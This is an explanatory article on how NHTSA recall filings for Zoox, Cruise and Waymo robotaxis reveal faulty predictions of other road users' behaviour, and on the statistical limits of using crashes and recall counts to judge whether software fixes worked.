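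Since the filing identifies misplaced confidence as the cause, the most promising test is a calibration check on cars emerging from driveways, which would compare the predicted probability that a car will pull out with how often such cars do. Suppose the model gives a probability of 95% in 20 independent cases, but six of the cars stop. If 95% were correct, six or more stops would occur in only about one in 3,000 such samples, so even a small sample could reveal the problem. The minADE might not reveal it, because that metric is calculated without the probabilities.

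A closed-loop test could show when this overconfidence leads to a crash. Two days after the collision, Zoox used simulation and analysis to confirm that the problem occurred only above 40 mph. Braking distance may partly explain this. At a deceleration of 8 m/s², a vehicle needs 20 m to stop from 40 mph but 11 m from 30 mph, so it has more room to correct a wrong prediction at the lower speed.

The simulated drivers would have to hesitate in some runs and pull out in others. If every car that edged forward also pulled out, the test would reward the same overconfidence that caused the crash.

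### What a recall filing can show

These filings are good evidence that the faults were real and reached public roads. They also show that a wrong prediction can contribute to a crash even when the car has detected the other vehicle. The table lists how many vehicles had the affected software, not how many made the mistake or how often.

In June 2022, a Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic when a speeding car approached in a right-turn lane. The Cruise car predicted that the other car would turn right into its path, so it braked hard in the intersection. The other car went straight and hit it. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) counts one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across oncoming traffic.

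The rate is based on only one event, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 4.9 million turns to one in 22,000. Even an exact rate would not show how often the prediction fails when a car speeds through a turn lane, because the filing does not include the number of those encounters.

Cruise also pointed out that its cars had driven over a million driverless miles by the time of the bus crash without another collision like it. However, the fault had entered the software only 70 days before the crash, so miles driven before then are not evidence that it was rare.

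Recall filings are not a representative sample of prediction errors. A wrong prediction may go unreported if another driver avoids the crash. A company's decision to file can also depend on discussions with the regulator. Cruise filed after NHTSA suggested a recall notice as the way to inform the public, according to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022). Recall counts are therefore a poor measure of which company has the best predictor.

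A filing also cannot establish that a fix works in other situations. Cruise determined that the bus crash would not recur after its update, but that does not show how the new software handles a lorry with a partly hidden trailer. A later release can introduce a new fault. Cruise's July 2022 update improved prediction in several ways, including in conditions like those of the left-turn crash, but six months later Cruise released the software behind the bus crash.

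A period without crashes after a fix is also weak evidence that the fix worked. The bus fault caused one collision in 70 days. If that was its true rate and the update had changed nothing, the chance of no such collision in the next 70 days would be e⁻¹, or 37%. With the same amount of driving per day, it would take about 210 days for this chance to fall to 5%. Measuring prediction errors in similar encounters would provide evidence much sooner.

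### Checking a fix after release

NHTSA investigated Zoox vehicles that braked suddenly and found that they had contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. In one case, a motorcycle hit a Zoox test vehicle from behind after the software had "incorrectly anticipated a collision", according to the chronology Zoox submitted. Zoox first argued that the braking was not a safety defect, but filed a recall in March 2025. NHTSA closed the investigation that month, citing the recall and before-and-after data showing that a software update had resolved the problem (NHTSA, *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles*, 2025).

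Zoox told NHTSA that neither of the two problems it had identified had recurred since April 2024. However, it introduced temporary measures that month and kept them in place until it updated its test vehicles in July and its driverless robotaxis in November, so only driving after those dates tests the updates on their own.

The robotaxi recalls of 2026 mostly describe faults other than wrong predictions. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane, and Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) concerns software that might not detect heavy smoke. NHTSA (2026) also opened an investigation after a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV, causing minor injuries. The agency's account does not attribute the collision to a wrong prediction.

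Another 2026 recall involved a problem that returned after a fix. Waymo cars had entered closed construction zones on freeways, partly because the software failed to recognise the zones. By 29 June, all of Waymo's driverless vehicles had an update meant to correct this, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recorded 11 more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. None caused a collision. Waymo has since stopped driving on freeways while it works on the problem.

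Some Waymo cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus drove on while its lights were still flashing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a software release that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. The cars sometimes inferred that they were blocking the bus and moved to get out of its way. On 17 November 2025, Waymo finished installing an update that gave priority to staying stopped. NHTSA is now checking that fix.

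On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA reports that most of the incidents it identified happened after the update, and it intends to find out what caused them.

This does not show that the update failed, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the update, while almost a year passed between the update and the query. With 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the following twelve, for example, 60% would have happened after the update, even though the monthly number fell from 10 to 2.5. Fleet size and the school calendar also affect the count. A better comparison would be the share of encounters with stopped school buses in which a car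 drove on, before and after the update.
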